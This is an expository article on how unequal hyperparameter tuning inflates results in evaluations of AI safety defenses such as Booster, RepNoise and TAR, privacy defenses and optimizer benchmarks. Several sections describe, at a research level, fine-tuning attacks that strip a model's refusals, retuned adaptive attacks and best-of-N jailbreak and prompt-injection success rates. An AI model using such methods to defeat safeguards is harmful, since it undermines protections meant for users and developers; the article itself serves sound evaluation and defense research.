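# Unequal tuning effort as a source of bias in evaluations of AI safety defenses

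## What gets tuned when a safety defense is evaluated

A safety defense is a measure that keeps a machine-learning model from behaving harmfully when someone tries to make it do so. It may be a special kind of training, a filter, or a change to the finished model. Few defenses come with a mathematical proof, so researchers judge them by experiment. They attack the new defense and some older ones in the same way, and report how often each attack succeeded. Every defense and every attack has settings to choose, and looking for good ones (tuning) takes time and computing power. If the researchers tune one method more than another, part of the difference in the results comes from the unequal tuning.

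The evaluation in *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is fairly typical. The paper proposes a defense for companies that let customers fine-tune a language model, that is, train it further on their own data. A customer can mix harmful examples into that data, and the model then stops refusing dangerous requests. During safety training, before the customer fine-tunes the model, Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalizes the model according to how much it would learn from that step. Huang and colleagues compared Booster with ordinary safety training alone and with several older defenses, including Vaccine and RepNoise. In their default attack, the customer's data held 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. They then gave each model 1,000 malicious instructions. The share of unsafe answers was 33.7% for ordinary safety training, 32.1% for RepNoise, 28.3% for Vaccine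 and 8.3% for Booster.

Booster's 8.3% share of unsafe answers was measured with the published defaults, λ = 5 and α = 0.1. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and α sets the size of the simulated harmful step. Lowering α to 0.01 reduced the share to 4.7%, while much larger values raised it above 70%, twice the figure for a model without Booster. The share was 5.2% with λ = 20 and 77.2% with λ = 100. Huang and colleagues write that both settings need careful tuning. Vaccine and RepNoise have similar settings. The attack has settings too, because it is itself a training run with a learning rate (the size of each training step) and a length.

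Settings of this kind are hyperparameters, which someone chooses before a training run or an attack starts and which the run does not learn from the data. A trial is one complete run with one choice of hyperparameters. The search space consists of the hyperparameters that vary and the range of values allowed for each, and a sweep is a systematic set of trials over it. The tuning budget is the number of trials, computing time or human hours used to find good hyperparameters for one method or attack. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing defenses like Booster, reports these quantities. Its sweep of Booster had 30 trials over twelve hyperparameters, with λ between 1 and 20 and α between 0.01 and 0.5. Most of its attacks had 40 trials for each model.

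Equal numbers of trials do not guarantee equal tuning, because each trial is more useful in a well-chosen search space. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) simulates 20-trial tuning of the same training method in a narrow search space and in a broader one that contains it. Both spaces looked reasonable in advance. For a standard image-recognition network, the median error was 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one. If these results had been reported as coming from two different methods, the gap could have been mistaken for progress.

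### The relative claim and the absolute claim

A baseline is an existing method, or no defense at all, that authors compare with their own proposal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it an experimental control, and reserves the term "strong baseline" for one that got at least as much care and computing power as the proposed method. An under-tuned baseline uses settings clearly worse than those a modest search would find. For example, Booster would be under-tuned if another paper used it as a baseline with λ = 100.

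The usual measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the behavior the defense should prevent. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025), for example, measures the share of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that get past the defense. Some studies grade the answers instead. Hossain and colleagues use the StrongREJECT score, which rates how useful a model's answer to a harmful request is on a scale from 0 to 1, so a higher score means the model is less safe.

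From such numbers a defense paper normally draws two conclusions. The relative claim is that the new defense does better than the baselines, and under-tuned baselines inflate it. The absolute claim is that the new defense withstands attack, and an under-tuned attack inflates that. The two can fail separately. When Hossain and colleagues ran Booster with its published default settings on the model Qwen3-8B, a weak fine-tuning attack brought the StrongREJECT score to 0.56. After they had swept Booster's hyperparameters it was 0.07. A rival defense scoring 0.30 would have beaten the first Booster and lost badly to the second. Yet under a stronger version of the attack every configuration they tried, default or swept, scored 0.82 or more. Tuning the baseline would thus have changed the ranking under the weak attack, and it would have done nothing for the claim that Booster resists a determined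 attacker. (The stronger attack also had more training steps and more harmful data, so that second result reflects the attacker's resources as well as tuning.)

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) also treats weak attacks and weak baselines as separate pitfalls, in research on defenses that try to stop a model from giving away its training data. The usual baseline in that field is DP-SGD, which adds noise to each training step. None of the five evaluations the paper re-examines included a DP-SGD baseline with more than 80% accuracy on a common image benchmark, although a well-tuned version reaches 88%.

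The absolute claim is harder to support. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes that an attack paper needs only one success under favorable conditions, while a defense paper implicitly claims that its defense holds against every attacker in scope. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence for a defense until one knows how hard anyone tried to make the attack work. Which settings should be tuned depends on what the attackers in scope can control. Huang and colleagues took their attack's learning rate from an earlier paper, which is defensible in their scenario because the company runs the fine-tuning and the attacker controls only the data. A fixed learning rate would be a poor test if the attacker had downloaded the model's weights and could choose the rate.

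### When the attack comes from another model

A weak attack can also distort a comparison between defenses. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RepNoise, attacked each defense at three learning rates and with two amounts of data, and measured the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the weakest of the six attacks, a baseline called Security Vectors scored 0.07 and RepNoise scored 0.08. Under the strongest, the baseline scored 0.66 and RepNoise scored 0.12. The two defenses would have looked equally good if the paper had tested only the weakest attack.

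Here the stronger attacks favored the new defense. The opposite happens when researchers tune an attack on the baseline, or on a model with no defense, and then reuse it unchanged on their own method. A defense changes the model, which also changes the learning rate or length of training at which an attack works best. The reused attack therefore has the best settings for the model it was tuned on, but not for the model with the new defense.

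Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible attack succeeds 60% of the time against the baseline and 50% against the new defense, but that attack settings tuned on the baseline succeed only 20% of the time against the new defense. A paper that reuses those settings will report 60% against 20%. The new defense will appear to have an advantage of 40 percentage points, when the real advantage is 10. The paper will also overstate the absolute protection, because an attacker who retunes will succeed half the time.

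The bias gets worse if the authors also choose their defense's hyperparameters by how well they stop that one fixed attack. The search then rewards any setting that weakens this particular attack, whether or not it makes the model harder to attack in general. In their sweep of Booster, Hossain and colleagues also find the best attack on the undefended model and then pick the defense settings that do best against it. But they then sweep the attack again on each defended model, and the scores quoted above come from after that sweep. Such retuning is the mildest form of adaptive attack, which is an attack designed or adjusted with knowledge of the particular defense it faces.

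### Why the bias is hard to see

A results table has one number per method and usually doesn't show the trials behind it. Rosati and colleagues' comparison table shows Vaccine at two values of its main hyperparameter, with scores close to those of the undefended model under most of the attacks. RepNoise has one row, with settings chosen by a grid search over four hyperparameters. A complete grid over the values listed in the appendix has 630 combinations. Two values are weak evidence that Vaccine cannot stop these attacks at any setting, though that may well be true. A reader who sees only the table has no reason to question how the defenses were tuned.

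In its own paper, RepNoise kept harmfulness between 0.08 and 0.13 under attacks that raised the undefended model's score to between 0.47 and 0.74. When Huang and colleagues later used it as a baseline, it was barely better than no defense. The two evaluations used different starting models, attacks and measures, so tuning is only one possible explanation for the gap, and the published figures are not enough to identify the cause.

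The usual checks also fail to catch a poorly tuned baseline. A poor baseline doesn't affect the new method's own results, as *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) notes, so nothing in them looks wrong. Significance tests don't help either, because they test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, and a badly tuned baseline reliably performs worse. Lin (2018) complained that papers on search engines kept reporting statistically significant improvements over "weak or inadequately-tuned baselines".

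Unequal tuning doesn't require dishonesty. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* points out that researchers control the baselines in their own papers and can handicap them by accident "even with everyone acting in good faith". Researchers know which settings matter in their own defense and roughly where the good values lie, but they seldom know this about a competitor's method.

Researchers who propose a defense also repair it when it fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced a defense called TAR, tested it against up to 26 attacks. The researchers added some of these after finding that they broke intermediate versions of TAR. This is good practice and makes the test of TAR more demanding. But it also gives TAR a long round of tuning that trial counts don't include and that a baseline taken ready-made from another paper doesn't get.

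Copied settings are the third route. Researchers normally run a baseline with the hyperparameters its inventors published, which is often sensible, and Hossain and colleagues did so for most of the defenses they rebuilt. They made exceptions for two defenses. SDD had little effect at its published learning rate, so they used a rate 40 times as high. CTRL made the model forget what it had learned when they trained it for the published 50 passes over the data, so they cut these to five. Both failures were obvious enough to prompt a change. If a copied setting had been only mediocre on the new model, they would probably have kept it and reported the result.

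### Three faults that are easily confused with it

Tuning on test data means choosing hyperparameters by their score on the same data that supply the final result. It exaggerates a method's performance even when there is no baseline. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, treats it separately from weak baselines, which it attributes to researchers selecting baseline models by a different procedure from the one they use for their own. A study that never tunes on test data can still give its own method 600 tuning trials and the baseline two. If a study tunes every method equally hard on the test data, all the scores will be too high, but the ranking may still be correct.

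Using too few random seeds makes results noisy. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so a result from one seed may be lucky or unlucky. Rosati and colleagues used a single seed unless they stated otherwise. More seeds would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not correct for an under-tuned baseline, which would still lose by about the same margin in repeated runs.

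If an attack is the wrong kind for a defense, it fails at every setting. Aerni and colleagues point to privacy defenses that disrupt the signal the standard attack relies on but remain vulnerable to a different strategy. Tuning the standard attack would not reveal this vulnerability. In practice, choosing the wrong attack is hard to separate from under-tuning, because the choice of attack can be treated as another hyperparameter, and a researcher with a fixed number of hours has to divide them between refining one attack and trying others.

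### The kinds of defense

Adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with changes too small for a person to notice. The defender generates such altered images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Ordinary training settings also affect robustness. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports that well-chosen hyperparameters alone gave better robustness to two classes of attack than leading defenses, including adversarial training.

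Privacy defenses protect the people whose data was used to train a model. The standard test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. DP-SGD provably limits how often such attacks can succeed, but it makes the model less accurate. Empirical defenses lack this guarantee and are meant to preserve more of the model's accuracy.

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge from a trained model. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) uses it to protect privacy and to reduce social bias in language models. An evaluation has to check that the material is gone and that the rest of the model still works.

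Safeguards such as Booster, RepNoise and TAR are meant to preserve a model's refusals when an attacker fine-tunes it to remove them. They matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The attacker can then choose every hyperparameter and run as many trials as they can pay for, and no company limits the learning rate or inspects the data.

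## How extra search alone produces an apparent advantage

Suppose two research groups independently develop the same defense and publish it under different names. One group tries 50 settings, the other tries one, and each reports its best result. The first group's version will almost always look better, even though the methods are identical. We can calculate the size of this false advantage with elementary statistics.

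### The expected best of k trials

Suppose that the scores of k trials are independent draws from one distribution, and that higher scores are better, such as the percentage of attacks that fail against a defense. Let F(v) be the probability that a single trial scores v or lower. The best of k trials scores v or lower only when all k do, which has probability F(v)^k. If F(v) = 0.9, one trial beats v 10% of the time, while at least one of 20 trials beats it 88% of the time. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) derives the expected best score from this expression and estimates it from trials that researchers have already run.

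If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is μ + σ·m_k, where

m_k = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Any of the k draws may turn out to be the largest, which gives the factor k. The other k − 1 draws must all fall below it, which gives the power of Φ. A University of Washington table puts m_k at 1.163 for five draws and 1.867 for 20. Cook, in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives 4.498 as the expected distance between the largest and smallest of 50 draws, and by symmetry m_k is half of that, 2.249.

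| Trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected gain when the standard deviation is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |

Suppose the defense lets through 30% of attacks at an average setting, with a standard deviation of 3 points between settings. On average, the group with 50 trials will report about 23% and the group with one trial will report 30%, a false gap of 6.7 points. If the second group had run five trials, it would have reported about 26.5%, and the gap would have been 3.3 points.

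Four extra trials for the baseline thus remove half of the false advantage. Later trials add much less. The formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24 standard deviations for 1,000 trials, which is only 9.7 points more than for 50 trials, at twenty times the effort. When the new method gets 50 trials, giving the baseline only one is therefore a much more serious problem than giving it 20.

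The direction of the error is also predictable. The 51 trials are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the group that searched more wins 98% of the time because it has 50 of them. If the other group has five trials instead of one, the larger group still wins 50 times in 55, or 91% of the time. This result assumes independent trials and no ties, but it doesn't require a normal distribution.

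When the methods do differ, the amount of search can decide which one wins. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a convolutional neural network on the task of sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network had higher expected accuracy for larger budgets. Comparing the methods at five trials each would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from comparing them at 50 each, although both comparisons gave the methods equal budgets. In a well-known case where budgets were unequal, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) attributes part of the language model RoBERTa's lead over its predecessor BERT to RoBERTa's larger tuning budget.

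### Better settings and lucky noise

A trial can score best because its settings are good or because it was lucky in its random seed, its test prompts or the grader's mistakes. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates quality from luck using reliability, r, the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality. When quality and luck are independent and normally distributed, r·σ·m_k of the gain from picking the best trial is real improvement, and the remaining (1 − r)·σ·m_k is overestimate.

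In the example, suppose repeating a trial with the same settings but new seeds and prompts changes its score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Luck then accounts for 2.25 of the total variance of 9, so r is 0.75. Of the 6.7 points the 50-trial group gained, about 5 come from better settings and about 1.7 from luck.

The 1.7 points disappear when the group measures its chosen settings again on fresh data. This kind of drop is called the optimizer's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006). The other 5 points remain because the group did find better settings, and anyone who uses its version will benefit from them. But those points come from the extra search rather than the idea behind the defense, since the other group would have found equally good settings with 50 trials of its own. Fresh data therefore corrects only the smaller part of the error,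 and a replication that reuses both groups' published settings will reproduce the 5-point gap even though the method itself has no advantage.

Publishing only the best of several scores can raise a model's leaderboard rank through almost nothing but luck. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test several private variants there and publish only the best score, and that Meta had 27 such variants running before it released Llama 4. To test the effect, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different variants of a larger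 model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though that gap may reflect some real difference in quality as well as luck.

More search doesn't always find better settings. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, re-examined tuning runs from seven earlier studies to see whether each search had abandoned an earlier choice that did better on separate test data. They excluded the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning had hardly improved on the initial settings. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the search had not abandoned a better choice. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on the test data than the settings the search had started from. A large tuning budget can therefore produce a good reported score and a worse method, although this seems to be uncommon.

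Luck also matters because the improvements that papers report are often small. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeated 200-trial searches 20 times each, keeping every other source of randomness fixed. The results varied about as much as when only a network's random initial weights changed. On the tasks they studied, the total variation from such arbitrary choices was about as large as the typical published improvement.

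### The same arithmetic for attacks

Evaluators also search on the attacker's side, where a trial often either succeeds or fails. Suppose each attack configuration breaks a defense with probability 0.1, independently of the others. All k configurations fail with probability 0.9^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^k. That is 10% for one configuration, 41% for five and 98.5% for 40. An evaluator who tried one configuration would probably call the defense robust, while one who tried 40 would almost certainly call it broken.

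A handful of failed attacks is weak evidence about the true risk. If five configurations all fail, the chance of success per configuration could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 40 failures the upper limit is about 7%, but an attacker who tries 100 configurations, each with a 7% chance of success, will almost always succeed at least once.

A finite search gives only a lower bound on attack success, because the search space may contain better attacks than those tried, and others may lie outside it. Willison (2026) makes this point about 6,000 failed attempts to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions, which in his view do not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail. Running more trials gives evidence only about the kinds of attack the evaluators thought to try.

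Developers who publish a defense's luckiest trial overstate the protection that users will get, whereas an attacker who gets lucky once has the harmful answer, or a copy of the model without its safeguards, and can keep it. But an apparent success may also come from a grader's error, and evaluators who report the strongest of 40 attack runs will pick up such errors. The true success rate of an attack is a lower bound on the defense's vulnerability, but the highest score from a noisy test may not be, which is one reason to rerun the strongest attack with new seeds.

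*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a request as jailbroken only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds 41% of the time, while all five succeed once in 100,000 cases. The stricter measure is useful for testing whether an attack is reliable, but it would be a poor measure of the danger from an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can keep trying.

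### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 98.5% assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. In published tests, success rises more slowly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injections, instructions hidden in the text that a model reads. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed 99% by the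 24th.

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own chance of success, θ, and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that survive N attempts is then approximately

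Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share of survivors falls as a power of N, much more slowly than 0.9^N, because the requests that remain after many attempts are mostly the hard ones. With α = 0.4 and β = 3.6, for example, the average chance is still 10%, but five attempts succeed on 31% of requests and 40 attempts on only 64%.

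Small tests can understate the risk. Feng and colleagues tried the obvious method of estimating each request's chance of success from 100 attempts and extrapolating to 1,000. Its predictions missed by 12 percentage points on average and were never too high, because a request that fails in all 100 attempts gets an estimated chance of zero. Their own method reduced the average error to 1.7 points. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against the model GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another with a single attempt, overtook it by the 15th, and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would have misidentified the stronger attack.

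Independence fails completely if all the configurations are variations on one idea. Suppose the 10% means that one defense in ten falls to every configuration and the other nine fall to none. Forty configurations then succeed no more often than one. The search for defense settings has a milder version of this problem, because developers normally test all settings on the same prompts. If those prompts are easy, every trial scores higher, which adds nothing to the gain from picking the best one. For normal scores with a correlation of ρ between any two trials, the expected gain shrinks from σ·m_k to σ·√(1 − ρ)·m_k. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the false gap of 6.7 points to 4.8.

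The gap can also be larger than the formula predicts. The formula assumes random search, in which earlier results don't influence later trials. Researchers who adjust settings by hand use earlier results, as does a search program that models them, so 50 of their trials may find settings as good as many more random trials would. The baseline's single trial uses its published default instead of a random setting. If that default is one standard deviation better than an average setting, the gap in the example falls to 3.7 points, but if it suits a new model badly, the gap widens.

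Equal spread is perhaps the least realistic assumption for safety defenses. If two methods have the same mean score but standard deviations of 3 points and 1 point, and each gets 20 trials, the more variable method's best score will be 3.7 points higher on average. Equal trial counts do not remove this difference, and it is debatable whether they should, since a user who can run 20 trials would do better with the more variable method. The spread also limits how much tuning can explain. With a standard deviation of 3 points, even 1,000 trials would not produce a gap like the 20 points between Booster and Vaccine in Huang and colleagues' results. But Booster's results varied by more than 70 points depending on its settings. Where settings matter that much, a few extra trials can raise the best score by far more than the example suggests, mostly because they help researchers avoid very bad settings.

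### What happens when every method gets the same advantage

If two methods have the same spread and the same number of trials, the term σ·m_k cancels when one subtracts their scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) provides a related experimental check by studying tuning on test data, which textbooks forbid.

Fregonara and colleagues tested eight network architectures on each of five tasks, two in image recognition (one used signals derived from images) and three in language, which makes 40 pairs of architecture and task. They made 30 runs for each pair. In each run, they split the data anew and trained 30 models with random settings, for a total of 36,000 models across the experiment. They then chose a winner from the same 30 models twice, once by its score on validation data, as textbooks recommend, and once by its score on test data.

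Tuning on the test data raised the average test score of all 40 pairs, by between 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points. For 35 of them, the increase was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. One of the image tasks, CIFAR-10, also had an independent set of similar images. On that set, the models chosen on test data averaged 86.12% and the models chosen on validation data averaged 86.16%, so the extra gain from tuning on the test data had been luck.

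Tuning on the test data affected rankings more when only one model was tuned this way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model on the test data and kept its rivals' validation-tuned scores, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. When they tuned every model on the test data, only two did. Both had been within 0.3 points of the neighbor they overtook, a gap well within the variation between runs. The best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

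This is good evidence that wrong rankings come more from unequal tuning than from tuning itself. The bad practice did little damage to the order when everyone followed it, but a lot when only one competitor did. The result also shows that inequality matters most when the gaps between models are small compared with the inflation. On CIFAR-10, where the gaps were large, the unfair comparison let only one of eight models overtake a rival.

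However, every model in this experiment got 30 trials, and only access to the test data was unequal. The claim that giving one model 50 trials and another only one would also scramble a ranking rests on the arithmetic above and the comparisons in later sections, not on this study. If anything, unequal trial counts should distort a ranking more. Tuning on the test data adds only luck to a search that has already found good settings, while a model given one trial misses both that luck and the better settings.

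The experiment also doesn't show that equal treatment is enough for a safety evaluation. It had no attackers, and its models were ordinary classifiers whose spread was fairly similar within each task. Defenses may differ much more in how they respond to extra attack effort, as the change in ranking at the 15th attempt suggests attacks do. And if every defense faced only a weak attack, even a fair ranking doesn't support an absolute claim about how well any of them works.

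## Optimizer comparisons repeated with matched tuning

An optimizer is the rule that updates a model's parameters during training. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to calculate how far to move each parameter to reduce the error. A better optimizer reaches the same error with less data and computing time, so researchers keep proposing new ones, usually with results showing that they beat the standard one.

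Optimizer comparisons give the cleanest evidence about unequal tuning. Two optimizers can train the same network on the same data and be compared on a single number, which for language models is the validation loss (the average error on text the model hasn't trained on). There is no attacker, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a new optimizer's lead shrinks when the only change is better tuning of the baseline, that tuning is almost certainly the reason.

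The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW. It updates each parameter w by the rule

w_(t+1) = w_t − η · m_t / (√v_t + ε) − η · λ · w_t

where m_t is a running average of recent gradients and v_t is a running average of their squares. Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, which pulls every parameter toward zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Users also choose how quickly the two averages forget old gradients, how much text the model processes in each step (the batch size), and a few other settings.

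### The claimed speedups against a well-tuned AdamW

Papers on new optimizers have often claimed speedups of 1.4x to 2x over AdamW. A 2x speedup means reaching the same loss with half the training text. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested such claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, which first appeared in 2025. They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text, which is about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter.

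Many of the earlier papers copied their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, which has a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues sped up AdamW by up to 2x on a model with about 100 million parameters by changing only that learning rate. This was as large as the speedup the new optimizers were supposed to have over AdamW.

They then tuned all eleven optimizers in the same way. For each one, they started near the settings in its original paper and listed several values to try for every hyperparameter (AdamW had eight). They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no single change helped. In one example, a longer warmup (the period in which the learning rate rises to its peak) lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch then lowered it to 3.263. This search can miss improvements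 that require changing two settings together, but it is much more thorough than copying existing settings.

A full search for every model size would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues ran it in six smaller experiments and identified the hyperparameters whose best values changed with the size of the model or the amount of data. They then retuned only those hyperparameters in six larger experiments, with models of up to 520 million parameters. To measure speedups, they fitted a curve of the form αD^(−B) + β to AdamW's loss as a function of the amount of data, D. They used the curve to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the loss of each other optimizer, and divided that by the amount the other optimizer had used.

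No optimizer exceeded 1.4x. The following results for four well-known optimizers are all from models with at most 520 million parameters.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | AdamW baseline behind the claim | Speedup in Wen and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2x | Learning rate below 0.0006 | No significant speedup |
| MARS | 2x | Similar to Sophia's | Below 1.2x on average for optimizers of its type |
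| Muon | 2x | Learning rate of 0.0008 to 0.0009 | About 1.3x |
| Soap | 1.4x | Tuned separately | 1.2x to 1.3x |

The claim for Soap was closest to the new measurement, and Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. Claims about Muon have varied with the baseline. Its inventors reported about 1.3x. The developers of the Kimi language models later reported 2x, but they used a notably low learning rate for AdamW. The company Essential AI then found only 1.1x to 1.2x. Muon was essentially the same each time, so the weak AdamW baseline is a plausible reason for the 2x figure.

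Sophia's developers, however, had tuned AdamW's learning rate. Their software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made high learning rates unstable, so the best rate they found was much lower than it would have been with proper shuffling. A baseline can therefore be weak even after honest tuning if a fault elsewhere in the experiment prevents good settings from working.

Some inflated claims have causes other than unequal tuning. Some papers compared optimizers partway through training, when the ranking can differ from the final one. Others used unusually little data or skipped the standard practice of lowering the learning rate toward the end of training.

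### Why identical settings are not fair

Some researchers try to be fair by giving every optimizer the same learning rate (η) and weight decay (λ). Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, which has a similar update rule. Lion uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, so apart from weight decay it moves every parameter by the same distance. Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* that Lion therefore needs a smaller learning rate. Both optimizers shrink each parameter by a fraction η · λ at every step, so a smaller η requires a larger λ to have the same effect. A comparison that fixed λ at 0.1 would be well tuned for AdamW and badly tuned for Lion, even though the paper would report the same setting for both.

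The leading optimizers also performed similarly enough that small tuning errors could change their order. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value reduced its lead over MARS, and a poor choice of one hyperparameter could reverse the ranking of Soap, MARS and Muon.

### The advantage that survived

Some differences remained after better tuning. AdamW scales each parameter's step separately, while Muon, Soap, Kron and Scion treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and transform the gradient by matrix multiplication. Each of these four was about 1.3x faster than AdamW on the smaller models. Matrix-based optimizers were also faster than AdamW in the AlgoPerf competition, which covers a wider range of training tasks. These methods therefore seem useful, even though some of the papers promoting them exaggerated their benefits.

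The speedup fell to about 1.1x for models with 1.2 billion parameters. This figure is less certain than the others because Wen and colleagues mostly predicted the best settings from the smaller models instead of searching again. They checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW at the compute-optimal amount of data, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. At the same amount of data, Soap had a noticeably higher loss than AdamW (2.940 against 2.905), but it had a lower loss in all three runs with more data. The predicted settings may have suited Soap badly in the compute-optimal run.

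With eight times the compute-optimal data, AdamW's loss was 2.752, while Muon, Soap and Nesterov AdamW reached 2.748 or 2.749. These gaps are about the size of the smallest improvement that Wen and colleagues counted during tuning. On ten tests of language ability, AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%, so the lower loss brought no visible practical benefit. The speedups also measure savings in training text rather than time. Matrix-based optimizers take longer per step, and a 10% longer step would cancel a 1.1x speedup.

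### Why two careful studies disagree about Muon

In a similar study at about the same time, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. They also found that several optimizers could beat a tuned AdamW, but they ranked them differently. On the largest models, AdEMAMix and MARS came first by a wide margin, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues, who did not test AdEMAMix, found Muon clearly ahead of MARS.

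Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Their batches had at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues tuned most extensively with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens. Small batches give noisy gradients, and MARS is designed to reduce noise, so Wen and colleagues suggest that small batches favored it. But in Semenov and colleagues' own tests on small models, MARS did poorly with 16,000 tokens per batch and rose to second place with 262,000. Batch size clearly affects the ranking, but larger batches seem to help MARS rather than hurt it.

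Learning rates are a more plausible explanation. For the models with 720 million parameters, Semenov and colleagues tried four learning rates for AdamW, and the highest, 0.001, worked best, so an even higher rate might have worked better. Wen and colleagues generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best for models with 520 million parameters. Semenov and colleagues tried only one learning rate for Soap on their 720-million-parameter models. However, they tested rates of up to 0.005 for an improved version of Muon and still chose 0.001, so a narrow range can't be the whole explanation.

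"Muon" also refers to different methods. The original version applies no weight decay to the main weight matrices. An improved version, D-Muon, adds it and did much better than the original at every model size that Semenov and colleagues tested. They list D-Muon among the most reliable alternatives to AdamW. Wen and colleagues used weight decay with Muon, so their results are more comparable to those for D-Muon. Comparing these versions removes part of the disagreement between the studies, but Semenov and colleagues still found that D-Muon did worse than MARS, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon did better.

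Semenov and colleagues also showed that the settings two optimizers share can decide which one ranks higher. The paper that introduced Soap used very little weight decay, lowered the learning rate to only 10% of its peak, and added an extra term to the loss. With these settings for both optimizers, Soap beat AdamW. When Semenov and colleagues increased the weight decay, lowered the final learning rate to 1% of the peak, and dropped the extra term for both, AdamW overtook Soap.

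Both studies were careful, and both support the broad conclusion that some optimizers beat a well-tuned AdamW by a modest amount. The order of the leading methods is much less certain. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives independent support for AdEMAMix, which beat AdamW there without a hyperparameter search of its own. AdEMAMix lost to ADANA, the optimizer the paper proposes, but that result is harder to interpret because the researchers set AdEMAMix's hyperparameters to mirror ADANA's.

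### How the search space decides the ranking

The same problem had affected comparisons of older optimizers. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) argued that the hyperparameter search space might be the most important cause of published rankings. They supported this by noting that some optimizers are special cases of others, which makes it possible to identify when a ranking must be wrong.

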